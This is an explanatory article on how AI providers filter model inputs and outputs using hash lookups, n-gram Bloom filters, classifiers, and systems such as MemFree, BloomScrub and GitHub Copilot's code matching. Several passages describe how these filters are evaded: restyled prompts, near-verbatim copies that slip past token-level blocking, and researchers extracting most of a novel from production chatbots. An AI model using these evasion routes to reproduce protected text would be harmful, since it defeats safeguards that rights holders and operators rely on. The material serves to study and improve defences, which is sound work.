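# Fingerprint matching and learned classifiers as filters on AI model inputs and outputs

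## What input and output filters do, and two ways to build them

An input or output filter is a program that screens what people send to an AI model, or what the model produces, and acts on anything that breaks a rule. Companies that run chatbots and image generators use filters to catch weapons instructions, copied song lyrics, child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get help that the model was trained to refuse. Filters are separate from the model's own training and are used alongside it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes systems that combine safety-trained models with input filters, output filters and other monitors as increasingly common, but adds that attackers still get past the safeguards at a high rate.

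Engineers build these filters in two ways. The first is to check each new item against a list of known bad items. The list normally stores fingerprints, also called hashes, instead of the items themselves. A fingerprint is a short code that a program computes from a file or text. The second way is to train a model, called a learned classifier, on examples until it can estimate how likely a new item is to belong to a forbidden category. Unlike a lookup, which only determines whether an item is on the list, a classifier can flag unlisted items.

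### Where a filter sits

The earliest place for a filter is the training data. NIST, the US standards agency, explained in a 2024 report on synthetic content that image models are more likely to be able to produce abuse imagery if their training data contained some. Developers can remove it with classifiers or by dropping websites known to host it, but this is hard to do well on data scraped from the open web. LAION-5B, a widely used collection of captioned images, still contained some CSAM after its makers tried to take out harmful content. A model trained on a perfectly clean dataset could still produce abuse imagery, since it can combine concepts that it learned from separate, lawful pictures.

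Filters can check the files users upload to a deployed model, the prompts they type and the model's output. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, compares hashes of uploaded images with databases of known CSAM. According to its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), it also runs several classifiers at once during conversations, all of them Claude models prompted or fine-tuned to detect particular violations. Runway, which makes image and video generators, says in *Our Approach to Child Safety* that it runs a hash check and a CSAM classifier on everything users provide, and uses other classifiers to look for attempts to create CSAM.

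*NeuroFilter* (2026) argues for filtering prompts because this can stop a request before the model does any computing to answer it. In tests reported in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026), a prompt filter cut the share of harmful prompts that a model answered from 73.2% to 2.4%, but refusals of safe prompts rose from 1.2% to 10.8%. A filter on the output checks what the model actually wrote, so it can catch forbidden content that an innocent prompt draws out. In Microsoft's *How to configure content filters with Azure OpenAI Service*, the jailbreak detector runs on the user's prompt, and the check for copied source code runs on the completion, the text that the model returns.

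*Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) notes that most production systems put separate guard models on the main model's inputs and outputs. Each guard needs its own model run, and neither has access to the main model's internal computation.

### What happens when a filter fires

A system can block the prompts and answers that a filter flags. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes how this works on its Azure OpenAI service. A request with a forbidden prompt fails with an error. A forbidden answer normally comes back empty, with a code that gives the reason. If the application streams text to the user as the model writes it, the user has already received everything up to the point where the filter fired. If the filter is down or too slow, the request goes through unfiltered, with an error message that the developer has to check for.

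Other responses are milder or slower. When source code in an answer matches a public repository, Microsoft's filter can annotate the answer so that the application can show where the code came from. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*, a guide for developers, lists sending content to human reviewers, acting against the account and making repeated misuse harder. CSAM also calls for a report, which in the United States goes to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). NCMEC also shares lists of hashes with companies. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* (2026) reports 11.4 million account bans for policy violations of every kind from January to June 2026, with 398,000 appeals and 42,000 bans overturned.

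How sure a system should be depends on which of these actions it takes. In the United Kingdom, the *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* would in some circumstances let a service remove an item based on a hash match alone, if the service has enough confidence in its matching technology. Otherwise, the service should treat the match as a reason to review the item. The *Draft Guidance on appropriate proportion of human review* (2026), from the British communications regulator Ofcom, covers intimate images shared without consent. Under it, providers should weigh the severity of the harm against how a wrong decision would harm the user, including through lost access and lost income, and consider how quickly they could reverse it.

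### Harms of identity and harms of meaning

Some rules concern one particular work or file. A chatbot that prints a protected song lyric breaks such a rule because somebody owns that lyric, while a new verse on the same theme would be fine. The words alone don't show that somebody owns them, so the filter needs something to compare them with. Microsoft sells filters like this for known lyrics, articles and recipes, and for code that matches public repositories on GitHub. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 3* explains that the right of reproduction in American law also covers non-literal copies with significant variations, as long as they are substantially similar to the original.

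NIST observes that consent, the only thing that separates an abusive intimate image from a lawful one, is not usually visible in the picture. A classifier can detect nudity, but not whether the person depicted agreed to the image being shared. In practice, labels for images shared without consent come mainly from victims, who add their own images to a hash list such as StopNCII.

Weapons instructions, by contrast, are harmful because of what they enable a reader to do, and any number of differently worded texts would enable it. A list of forbidden passages catches only the passages on it. Operators do use keyword block lists, which stop the most blatant requests. But many of the listed words have harmless uses, a block list cannot weigh context as a classifier can, and persistent users find wording that is not on the list.

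Detecting child sexual abuse material (CSAM) takes both methods. Fingerprint (hash) matching can recognise "known" CSAM, which someone has already confirmed and fingerprinted, each time it reappears. "Novel" CSAM is on no list, so a classifier has to judge it by what it shows. Anthropic made 15,079 reports to NCMEC in the first half of 2026, of which 12,614 came from hash matching and 2,018 from its classifier for novel material. Because nobody knows how much the classifier missed, these counts don't measure how much novel material there was.

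Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, formalize the division between lists and meanings. They call a guard exact if it blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. For a model that can produce any string of text, they prove that an exact guard exists if and only if some algorithm can decide whether any given string is forbidden. If such an algorithm exists, it can serve as the guard. Conversely, if an exact guard exists, an algorithm can decide whether a string is forbidden by searching through prompts and random seeds until the model produces that string, then checking whether the guard blocks it.

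A list of banned phrasings passes this test. Rules about what a program does when it runs, or about what someone would do if they followed a text's instructions exactly, fail it for the same reason that no algorithm can determine for every program whether it will halt. Every guard for such a rule misjudges infinitely many strings, and a guard that blocks everything forbidden also blocks infinitely many harmless outputs.

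The theorem does not rule out useful filters, because the misjudged strings may be ones that nobody ever writes, and it sets no minimum average error rate. Exact enforcement is also possible if outputs have a maximum length, although the proof does not establish what resources it would require. Amer and colleagues recommend writing a meaning-based rule as a tolerated error rate, under a stated pattern of use and a stated adversary. Even a filter that enforces a list perfectly offers limited protection if the list omits most of what its writers were worried about.

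### From exact lookup to learned judgement

Several techniques fall between exact matching against a list and a learned classifier, and they differ mainly in how much an item can change and still match.

Exact lookup finds a match only if the item, or a stretch of it, is identical to a listed one. For whole files, operators usually use a cryptographic hash, which is designed to produce a completely different code if even one pixel or letter changes. False matches are so rare that operators can ignore them, but any alteration to the file, even an accidental one, prevents a match.

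A perceptual hash is a fingerprint that stays nearly the same when someone resizes, compresses or slightly alters an image. The system measures the distance *d* between two fingerprints, for example by counting the digits in which they differ. An upload *x* with fingerprint *h*(*x*) matches if some fingerprint *h*′ in the list *D* satisfies *d*(*h*(*x*), *h*′) ≤ *ε*, where *ε* is a chosen threshold. A larger *ε* catches more altered copies but also more unrelated pictures. A collision occurs when two different items have the same fingerprint, or fingerprints close enough to match. Evasion means changing a forbidden item so that a filter no longer flags it.

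Perceptual hashing compares how images look rather than what they depict. In an example from Ofcom's *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022), very similar photographs of different hamburgers may match, but very different photographs of the same hamburger should not.

An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network produces for an item, so that items with similar meanings get similar numbers. A system can compare a new item's embedding with those of listed items, again using a threshold, to find items with a similar subject even if their pixels differ. The attempt to filter illegal images out of LAION-5B used embeddings from CLIP, a network trained on pictures together with their captions.

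A learned classifier makes its decision using parameters learned from training examples, without consulting a list of fingerprints. It returns a score or a grade, which the operator again compares with a threshold. Microsoft, for example, grades hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm at four severity levels, from safe to high.

Lookups and classifiers differ in how they treat an item that resembles nothing on any list. A lookup flags such an item only by mistake, whereas a classifier is supposed to flag it if it is harmful. A lookup can still use a neural network. NeuralHash, which Apple developed to detect CSAM, uses one to convert an image into a fingerprint, which the system then compares with a list. Microsoft describes its checks for known text and code as classification models, although they too look for matches to known material.

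### Counting the errors

A filter's recall is the share of harmful items it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless items it flags. Its precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful. Precision depends on recall, the false positive rate, and how common harmful items are, and people often overlook the last of these.

Suppose a service receives 10 million uploads a day, of which 100 are abusive and 80 of those are known. A lookup finds 95% of the known ones and wrongly matches one upload in a million. A classifier finds 90% of all 100 and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other uploads.

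| Invented example, per day | Lookup | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive uploads flagged | 76 | 90 |
| Abusive uploads missed | 24 | 10 |
| Harmless uploads flagged | 10 | about 10,000 |
| Recall | 76% | 90% |
| False positive rate | 0.0001% | 0.1% |
| Precision | 88% | 0.9% |

The classifier catches more, including novel material that is out of the lookup's reach. But a reviewer working through its flags would find one abusive upload in about 112. A false positive rate of 0.1% sounds strict until one remembers that it applies to nearly 10 million harmless uploads. If *p* is the share of uploads that are abusive, *R* the recall and *F* the false positive rate, then

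precision = *pR* / (*pR* + (1 − *p*)*F*)

and here *p* is only one in 100,000. If 1% of uploads were abusive, the very same classifier would have a precision of about 90%. At the original rate, it would have to bring its wrong flags down from 10,000 a day to about 12 to be as precise as the lookup.

The lookup does so well here because the example gives it a false match rate of one in a million. Real perceptual hashes can be set to match much more loosely, as Amazon's were in 2025, when it scanned billions of pieces of public web content for known CSAM before training its AI models on them. According to Amazon's transparency report for that year, the scan flagged 1,098,047 items, which the company removed from the training data and reported to NCMEC. Human reviewers later confirmed 4,376 of them. Amazon (2026) told the chairman of the US Senate Judiciary Committee in a letter that it had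 retracted the other 1,093,671 reports.

That is a precision of 0.4%, lower than the imaginary classifier's, for a tool that compared files with a database of known material. Amazon said it had deliberately chosen an over-inclusive threshold so as not to miss anything, according to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026). Amazon describes 99.60% of the flagged items as false positives, but the false positive rate is the share of harmless items that are flagged. A million wrong flags among billions of harmless items is a rate below 0.1%.

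Losing a million harmless files out of billions probably did the training data little damage, but the reports were a bigger problem. NCMEC received more than a million reports of AI-related CSAM in 2025, and the "vast majority" came from Amazon, according to Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*, so most of that year's reports were about files that were not CSAM. British regulators have tried to address this kind of trade-off. The *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for search services* call for "an appropriate balance between precision and recall" in perceptual matching, and Ofcom's draft guidance adds that a service which favours recall will probably need more human review. Amazon's reviewers examined the flagged files only after the reports had been sent.

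## Exact lookup: cryptographic hashes, text indexes and Bloom filters

Exact lookup rules out the loose matches that led to Amazon's retracted reports. Most of its mistakes are misses, which are fairly easy to reason about.

### Whole files

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a code of fixed length. SHA-256, a widely used one, produces 256-bit codes, of which there are about 10⁷⁷. It scrambles its input so thoroughly that the codes of different files behave like independent random draws. A service that checked 10¹⁵ uploads against a billion listed files would make 10²⁴ comparisons and expect about 10⁻⁵³ accidental matches.

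In 2004 researchers deliberately constructed two different files with the same code under MD5, an older function, and in 2017 others did the same for SHA-1. But making an innocent picture match an entry on somebody else's list would require building a file that matches an existing code, and nobody has published a practical way to do that.

The same scrambling makes the method miss altered files, because changing one bit of a file changes about half the bits of its hash. The hashes of two nearly identical photographs are no closer together than those of a photograph and a spreadsheet, so an operator cannot catch altered copies by loosening a threshold. Cropping a picture changes its bytes, and so does saving it again or sending it through an app that strips out the camera data. But nobody can reconstruct a photograph from its hash, so NCMEC can share its lists with companies without sharing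 any images.

### Passages of text

A text filter looks for shared stretches of words instead of hashing whole files, which is of little use for text because people and models rarely copy an entire document. The filter's builders split each listed text into overlapping runs of *n* consecutive words, called n-grams, and store them in an index. With *n* = 5, the sentence "The lighthouse keeper counted seven ships before dawn" gives four n-grams, the first running from "the" to "seven" and the second from "lighthouse" to "ships". A text of *L* words gives *L* − *n* + 1 n-grams.

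The filter splits each new text into n-grams in the same way and looks up each one. Because the n-grams overlap, any copied stretch of at least *n* words contains a complete listed n-gram, wherever the copying starts. Changing one word affects only the n-grams that include it, at most *n* of them, so an unchanged stretch of at least *n* words on either side can still produce a match.

Before cutting the text, the filter usually normalises it by converting it to lower case and reducing each run of spaces and line breaks to a single space. It may also drop punctuation. The builders have to normalise the listed texts in the same way, or copies will not match them. Normalising stops a stray capital from hiding a copy, but it only removes differences that the builders anticipated.

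Increasing *n* reduces false matches on stock phrases that many people have written independently, but it also causes the filter to miss more copied passages that are short but distinctive.

### Bloom filters

An index of a billion n-grams stored as SHA-256 hashes takes up 32 gigabytes. A Bloom filter, which Burton Howard Bloom devised in 1970, does not store the entries, so it can support the same lookups in a little over one gigabyte if the operator accepts a small rate of false matches.

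A Bloom filter is a row of *m* bits, all initially 0, and *k* hash functions. Each function maps an entry to one position in the row. To add an entry, the program computes its *k* positions and sets the bits there to 1. To check a new item, it computes that item's *k* positions and reads the bits. If any of them is 0, the item is definitely not on the list. If all are 1, the item is probably on the list, but the match may be false because other entries may together have set those bits.

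A Bloom filter never misses a listed entry, because adding the entry set all its bits to 1 and the program never sets a bit back to 0. An operator cannot delete an entry from a simple Bloom filter, because clearing its bits might also clear bits that another entry uses. To remove an entry, the operator has to rebuild the filter or keep a second list of exceptions.

The false positive rate follows from counting how full the row is. Suppose the list has *n* entries (this *n* has nothing to do with the length of an n-gram). Adding them sets a bit *kn* times, and each time a given bit has a chance of 1 − 1/*m* of being left alone. It is therefore still 0 at the end with probability (1 − 1/*m*)^(*kn*), which is very nearly e^(−*kn*/*m*). An unlisted item causes a false match only if all *k* of its bits are 1, so the rate is

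p ≈ (1 − e^(−kn/m))^k

With 10 bits per entry and 7 hash functions, *kn*/*m* is 0.7 and e^(−0.7) is about 0.497. The fraction of bits set to 1 is therefore about 0.503, and the false-positive rate is that fraction to the seventh power, or about 0.8%. If the operator doubles the list without enlarging the row, the rate rises to about 14%. If the number of hash functions is adjusted to suit, each extra 4.8 bits per entry cuts the rate by a factor of ten.

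That 0.8% applies to a single lookup. A text of a few hundred words requires hundreds of lookups, and with 200 the chance of at least one false match is about 80%. A filter that blocked an answer after one hit would be unusable at this setting. It would need more bits per entry, or a second check of every hit against the full list. Google's Chrome browser used to screen web addresses with a Bloom filter on the user's computer, and ran the full check only when the filter reported a hit.

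### MemFree: checking one token at a time

Language models memorize parts of their training data and sometimes reproduce them, which can expose private information or copy protected work. In *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) built a filter that stops practically all verbatim copying to see what memorized content a model would still reveal.

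One defence is to compare each finished answer with the training data and have the model try again if it matches. This has two weaknesses. When the model assigns a very high probability to a memorized text, it may produce the same text on every attempt, so the user gets no answer. The check also misses answers that start by copying a text and then diverge from it, because the answer as a whole doesn't match.

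MemFree filters a language model's output while the model is writing. The model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. MemFree joins the proposed token to the nine before it and looks up this 10-gram in a Bloom filter built from the training data. If the lookup finds a match, MemFree sets that token's probability to zero and the model chooses among the rest. MemFree has already checked the earlier 10-grams, so each proposed token needs only one lookup. Ten thousand lookups took about 50 milliseconds on one processor core.

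Ippolito and colleagues saved space by listing only 10-grams that recur in the training data, since models are most likely to memorize repeated text. For the Pile, a public collection of about 800 gigabytes, the filter took up 1.6 gigabytes, compared with 40.5 gigabytes if it had listed every 10-gram.

The test of MemFree used GPT-Neo, a family of open models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters, trained on the Pile. The filter held every 10-gram that occurred at least ten times in the Pile, and had a false positive rate of 1%. The model received the first 50 tokens of each of 30,000 passages from the Pile, some repeated there far more often than others, and generated the next 50. Without the filter, the largest model reproduced more than 12,000 passages verbatim. With the filter, it reproduced four, all of which occurred fewer than ten times in the Pile and so were not in the filter.

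MemFree seems to have changed little in ordinary use, as most continuations needed fewer than five changed tokens out of 50. Ippolito and colleagues also estimated a worst case by counting the reference answers in standard benchmarks that contain a listed 10-gram, which a filtered model could not reproduce word for word. In most of the benchmarks, only slightly more than 1% of the 10-grams produced a hit, which is about the Bloom filter's false-positive rate. Whole answers were much more likely to contain a hit. In BillSum, a set of summaries of American bills, 88.6% of the summaries contained at least one, often the name of a statute. MemFree would only need to change a few tokens in such a summary, but a filter that withheld any answer with a hit would have blocked nearly nine summaries in ten.

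Results were worse for other languages because GPT-Neo's vocabulary was designed around English. It splits foreign words into many small tokens, so ten tokens may cover only two or three words. In a Russian benchmark, 42.9% of all 10-grams were hits.

### Why near-copies still got through

MemFree is close to the exact guard that Amer and colleagues proved possible for lists, but it still let memorized content through. Ippolito and colleagues measured this with BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 for how many short word sequences two texts share, and counted anything above 0.75 as memorized. For passages that the model would otherwise have copied, MemFree lowered the average score only to about 0.6 at every model size. Some continuations were still so close to the original that a reader would call them copies. The filter had changed only a few tokens in these, for instance one after every run of ten.

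The filter removes one token at a time, but the model's parameters still encode the passage. The next most likely token is often a trivial variant, such as a misspelling, a different punctuation mark or "&" in place of "and". The text so far still closely resembles the original, so the model continues the passage. In 0.16% of cases, filtering made the output noticeably more similar to the original.

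Models can also reproduce memorised text in an altered style when no filter is in place, if the prompt is in that style. Ippolito and colleagues gave versions of GPT-3 and PaLM, much larger models from OpenAI and Google, the openings of well-known texts, both in their original form and superficially restyled. The models often continued from memory in the new style. One version of GPT-3 continued 30 of 42 open-source licences when the prompt was in its original form, and 25, 25 and 13 of them in the three restyled forms. An index that ignored case and spacing would have caught these. It would have missed some of the text that got past GitHub Copilot's filter in the same study, because some of the wording had changed as well.

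Later measurements suggest that exact matching misses more as models grow. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) gave models 50 tokens of a training text and calculated the probability that they would produce the next 50. They called a passage extractable if that probability was at least one in a thousand. For the open model OLMo 2 32B, 1.42% of 10,000 Wikipedia passages were extractable word for word. Allowing up to five token edits raised this to 2.57%. Both figures are lower bounds in practice, because the method can miss some of the ways a model might reproduce a passage.

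They also tested Meta's Llama 2 models on *The Great Gatsby*. They could extract 76 passages only in altered form from the smallest model (7 billion parameters), and 1,606 from the largest (70 billion). For 1,289 of the 1,606, the model had zero probability of producing the exact text under the sampling settings used. One altered version, which had a probability of 0.777, differed from the original by a single space beside a dash. Normalising the spacing would make that one match, but other variants had different spelling or slightly different syntax. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) also treats exact equality as too strict a test for copies thousands of tokens long.

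Any list compiled from training data may also lack some texts that a model can complete word for word. Liu and colleagues showed in 2025 that models can do this with some texts that never appeared verbatim in training, a result that *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) set out to replicate.

Adjusting *n* does not solve the problem. *Evaluating Copyright Takedown Methods for Language Models* (2024) tested MemFree with n-grams of 6, 12 and 24, and near-duplicates got past it at all three settings. At 24, the model was almost as useful as without the filter, but the filter prevented less copying than at 6 or 12.

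A looser test of similarity would catch more near-copies, but it could also flag text that wasn't copied. Ippolito and colleagues warn that their 0.75 cut-off probably both overcounts and undercounts memorization, and that a filter built on it could produce many false positives. This might happen with code, because there are only so many sensible ways to write a short function. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) applied the same cut-off to OLMo-3-32B after further training on a set of Python functions. The model completed 1.6% of them almost verbatim, compared with 1.2% for a reference model without that training. A filter that blocked every near-match would therefore mostly have blocked code that the model could have written without the extra training. BloomScrub, a later system, still uses a Bloom filter to find copied passages and has a model rewrite them.

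### Lists of words and names

Some lists contain single words or names, and these tend to block too much because a name appears in all kinds of sentences about everyone who has it. A run of ten words is usually enough to identify its source.

In late November 2024, people noticed that ChatGPT broke off whenever the name "David Mayer" came up. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) attributed this to a hard-coded filter on the model's output and listed five more names with the same effect. According to 404 Media, typing one of the names anywhere in a prompt, even in the middle of a conversation, produced an error message and ended the chat. Disguising "David Mayer" in the prompt made no difference, as one would expect if the filter checks the output, where the name has to appear in its ordinary form.

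The list probably grew out of complaints about false statements. Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, threatened to sue OpenAI after ChatGPT wrote that he had gone to prison for bribery, when he had actually exposed misconduct by others. The dispute ended in April 2023, when OpenAI agreed to filter out the false claims. The first name may have been added to the list then, according to Ars Technica. The list also included Jonathan Turley, a law professor against whom ChatGPT had made up accusations, although he had not sued and said OpenAI never contacted him.

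Hood had objected to one false claim about himself, but the filter suppressed every statement, true or false, about anyone called Brian Hood. Ars Technica pointed out that a teacher with a pupil called David Mayer could not have used ChatGPT to sort a class list. The block was also incomplete, because the names still worked in OpenAI's interface for developers.

An attacker could also use a listed name to cut off another user's session without that user knowing why, as Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer at Scale AI, showed. Operators also keep lists of known jailbreak strings, which have the advantage that few people type them by accident.

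OpenAI told reporters that one of its tools had flagged the name "David Mayer" by mistake, and it lifted the block within about a week of the first complaints. The Deccan Herald reported that the tool had flagged the name to protect privacy. The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* found that several of the other names still triggered the error afterwards.

### Reasons, updates and predictability

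Operators still have good reason to use lookups. When an index flags an item, a reviewer can compare it with the entry it matched, and so can a user who appeals, if the operator shows them the entry. By contrast, it is often hard to work out which part of a text produced a classifier's score. A Bloom filter doesn't store its entries, so an operator who uses one also needs the full index to explain a match.

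Updates are also quick. A new entry takes effect at the next lookup, and so does a removal from an ordinary list, which is how OpenAI could unblock "David Mayer" and leave the other names blocked. To change how a classifier scores one kind of text, engineers usually have to collect examples, retrain it and test it again, because retraining can shift its scores on unrelated text.

A lookup is also predictable. The same item gets the same result until somebody edits the list, and adding an entry never unblocks another one. Engineers can calculate a Bloom filter's false positive rate before deploying it, whereas they have to estimate a classifier's rate from test data, and the estimate may not hold when users send inputs unlike that data.

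But a match shows only that the item is on the list. Whether it belongs there depends on whoever maintains the list, and OpenAI declined to comment on individual cases among the remaining names.

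## Catching reproduced books, code and music

Several companies now use filters to catch copied material in their models' output. One of the better documented filters is in GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant that was trained on public code and sometimes reproduces it.

### Code from public repositories

GitHub compares each Copilot suggestion and the code around it, about 150 characters in all, with an index of every public repository on its site. It includes the surrounding code because a short suggestion may finish a passage that the user has already mostly typed. Customers can have Copilot discard any suggestion that matches, or show it with links to the matching files and any licence found there. GitHub allows only 10 to 20 milliseconds for the search, which covers billions of files.

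Typically, less than 1% of Copilot's suggestions match code in GitHub's index of public repositories. The true rate of copying could be higher, because the index leaves out private repositories and code hosted elsewhere. GitHub refreshes the index only every few months, so recent code is missing, and a link to matching code may lead to a file that has since been moved or deleted. Copilot also doesn't check suggestions that the user has edited, and altered copies got past its filter when Ippolito and colleagues tested it in 2022.

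Microsoft's Azure filter for protected code runs the same search, so a company can also check code written by another model against GitHub's index.

In an early trial in 2021, GitHub searched 453,780 Python suggestions that Copilot had made to GitHub staff for overlaps with the training code of at least 60 "words", counting every bracket and punctuation mark as a word. It found 473 matches. Removing near-duplicates left 185, and only 41 of those looked like recitation to the engineer who sorted them. The other 144 were repetitive strings, standard lists such as the Greek alphabet or the prime numbers, and code that almost any programmer would write for the task.

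The lookup correctly found matching code in the training data for these 144, but they were false alarms because nobody would call the result a quotation. Even the 41 included the GNU General Public License, a standard open-source licence whose opening lines permit anyone to copy it word for word. It appeared more than 700,000 times in Copilot's training data.

Showing the source is a sensible response to matches like these because users can judge whether they matter. It works less well when the same code is in many places. All 41 recitations appeared in at least ten files, and 35 appeared in more than a hundred. GitHub lists all the matches it detects. *Generative Code Assistance* explains that Google's code features cite a page when they quote it at length, and try to pick a popular source if there are several. A popular copy isn't necessarily the original, and its licence may differ from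 the one the author chose.

The two companies also divide the legal risk differently. GitHub promises to cover customers against copyright claims if they block matching suggestions. It extended this promise to business customers who let matches through, provided they comply with the licences shown. Google tells users that they are responsible for complying with any licence.

### Google's recitation check

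When Google's Gemini models stop generating text, they return a code that gives the reason. Google Cloud lists RECITATION as one of these codes, separate from those for block-listed terms and safety violations. Google's *Troubleshooting guide* explains only that the output "may resemble certain data". It doesn't specify how long a match must be or what Google compares the output with.

In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) report that Gemini 2.5 Pro often returned an empty answer with this code, start and end positions, and the title of a book, such as *Twilight*, *The Hunger Games* or *Sapiens*. The titles suggest that Google looks passages up and doesn't just judge whether the writing seems professional. The researchers conclude that Google keeps copies of these books in the system that serves the model. That goes slightly further than the evidence, because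 an index of hashed passages, each labelled with its title, could produce the same message without containing any readable text.

Developers have complained of false alarms. In *FinishReason::RECITATION issue wtih my own content via API*, Halas described using Gemini to translate and modify text from Halas's own website. The model kept stopping, and every source it cited was a page on that site. A forum reply said the check could not be turned off. Another developer, Daniel, had the same trouble with contracts and reports that users had uploaded themselves. Two complaints are too few to show how common this is, but they illustrate a limit of any index of web pages, which can identify where a passage appears but not whether the person asking for it has the right to use it.

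### Audio fingerprints

For music, operators need a fingerprint that survives compression and background noise. Avery Wang described a well-known design in 2003 for the song-recognition service Shazam. A program charts how loud each frequency is at each moment and keeps only the peaks. It then stores pairs of nearby peaks and the time between them. A clip matches a listed recording if many of its pairs occur in that recording in the same order and spacing. Noise hides some peaks and adds others, but enough of the original peaks usually survive for a match.

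AI music services use such fingerprints in at least two places, including on songs that some services let users upload for the model to build on. Suno checks these uploads with technology from Audible Magic, which has long identified music for online platforms. Stable Audio 2.0 does too, according to Water & Music's *How music AI content and copyright detection actually works*.

Fingerprinting can also be applied to a model's output. Udio, a competitor of Suno, agreed in April 2025 to have its tracks fingerprinted as they are generated. Audible Magic (2025) adds them to a database, and Music Business Worldwide's *Udio and Audible Magic team up to tackle rights management* explains that streaming services and distributors can then identify tracks that came from Udio. This list contains Udio's own output instead of protected works. A match helps a streaming service label or exclude AI music,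 but it doesn't show that the track copied anything. There will also be checks for infringement, according to the announcement's title.

According to *Build music generation into your apps with Lyria 3 models* (Gupta and Miyara, 2026), Google also uses filters to compare the output of its music generator, Lyria 3, with existing content. Google Cloud's *Lyria* calls this recitation checking and lists it beside "artist intent checks", presumably for prompts that ask for a particular musician. Neither page gives error rates.

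This kind of fingerprint identifies a particular recording of a song. If a model generates a protected melody with a new voice and tempo, the peaks fall in different places and the lookup will probably miss it. Software that compares melodies and chords can find cover versions, but it has to tolerate much larger differences, and it may match unrelated songs because many share a chord sequence.

### BloomScrub: rewriting the quotes

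Blocking a whole answer because of one copied sentence wastes the rest. MemFree avoids this by blocking single tokens, but it lets near-copies through. *Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduced BloomScrub, which finds the copied passages and has a language model rewrite them.

The operator first normalises the protected works and adds every 25-character run in them to a Bloom filter. When the model finishes an answer, the program looks up every 25-character run in it. Neighbouring runs overlap by 24 characters, so a copied sentence produces an unbroken series of hits, which the program merges into one quote. A series of *k* hits makes a quote of *k* + 24 characters, so 76 hits make a quote of 100 characters.

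If the longest quote reaches a limit the operator has set, the program sends the answer and its quotes to the rewriting model with an instruction to reword them. It checks the new version and repeats the process up to a fixed number of times. If a long quote remains, the system can refuse to answer.

Zhang and colleagues tested BloomScrub on a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, further trained on 28,000 *New York Times* articles and, separately, on 10,000 articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*. They gave the model the first 200 tokens of an article and let it write the next 200. With no filter, about 20% of its outputs contained a quote of more than 100 characters. BloomScrub reduced this to 0.0% for the *Times* and 0.1% for CNN and the *Daily Mail*, even before any refusals. The table shows the longest overlap with the true continuation in any output, and how well the model could still answer factual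 questions about the articles.

| Method | Longest overlap, *Times* (characters) | Longest overlap, CNN/*Mail* (characters) | Factual score, *Times* | Factual score, CNN/*Mail* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 542 | 314 | 47.9% | 27.7% |
| Instruction not to copy | 542 | 575 | 44.2% | 27.4% |
| MemFree | 73 | 164 | 45.0% | 25.8% |
| BloomScrub | 54 | 50 | 47.8% | 27.7% |

Instructing the model not to reproduce protected text did not improve the worst case. BloomScrub had the shortest overlaps and lost almost no factual knowledge. On the CNN and *Daily Mail* articles, however, R-CAD, which steers the model away from a retrieved source text, scored better on an average of several similarity measures. R-CAD also sometimes ran words together or invented them.

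Shorter quotes were harder to remove. Without refusals, 10.9% of the *Times* outputs and 5.6% of the others still contained a quote of more than 50 characters. Many of these quotes included long names that nobody could sensibly reword, such as "the Fundamentalist Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints", which is 62 characters long. Refusing to answer when such a quote remained brought both figures to zero, but it meant that a long name alone could cause a refusal. It also slightly lowered the relevance ratings, from 2.9 to 2.6 out of 5 for the *Times*.

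With refusals switched on, Zhang and colleagues can certify that no answer contains a verbatim quote longer than the chosen length from the indexed works. The guarantee holds because a Bloom filter never misses an entry. False matches can only cause needless rewriting or refusals.

The certificate does not cover paraphrase or works missing from the index. It also permits a near-copy that departs from the original often enough to keep each quote short. In the tests, BloomScrub's outputs differed more from the original articles than MemFree's did, because the rewriting model reworks the text as a whole, but it is not guaranteed to do so. Zhang and colleagues describe removing verbatim quotes as a first step that is probably not sufficient. The program also needs the finished answer before it can start, and each round of rewriting takes another model run, so it would be poorly suited to a chatbot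 that streams its text.

### What got through in production

*Extracting books from production language models* reports tests of the safeguards on four commercial systems, run between mid-August and mid-September 2025. The researchers recovered 95.8% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. They counted only near-verbatim passages of at least 100 words, which rules out coincidence. As a control, they tried a novel published after the models were trained and recovered nothing.

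These percentages can't be used to rank the models, because the settings differed between them. This novel was also an unusually bad case, and most of the experiments recovered 10% or less of a book. Still, the researchers recovered nearly all of four books from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, two of them still in copyright in the United States. Extraction from Gemini and Grok didn't require a jailbreak. The Harry Potter run on Claude cost about $120, which makes the method impractical for pirating novels, but the results show that the safeguards on these systems could fail for hundreds of consecutive pages.

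The researchers notified the companies and waited 90 days before publishing. The same approach still worked on some of the systems at the end of that period. All four models now have successors, so the results provide little information about the filters on current models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had disappeared from Claude's interface by the end of November 2025, and Google describes the Gemini 2.5 models as deprecated.

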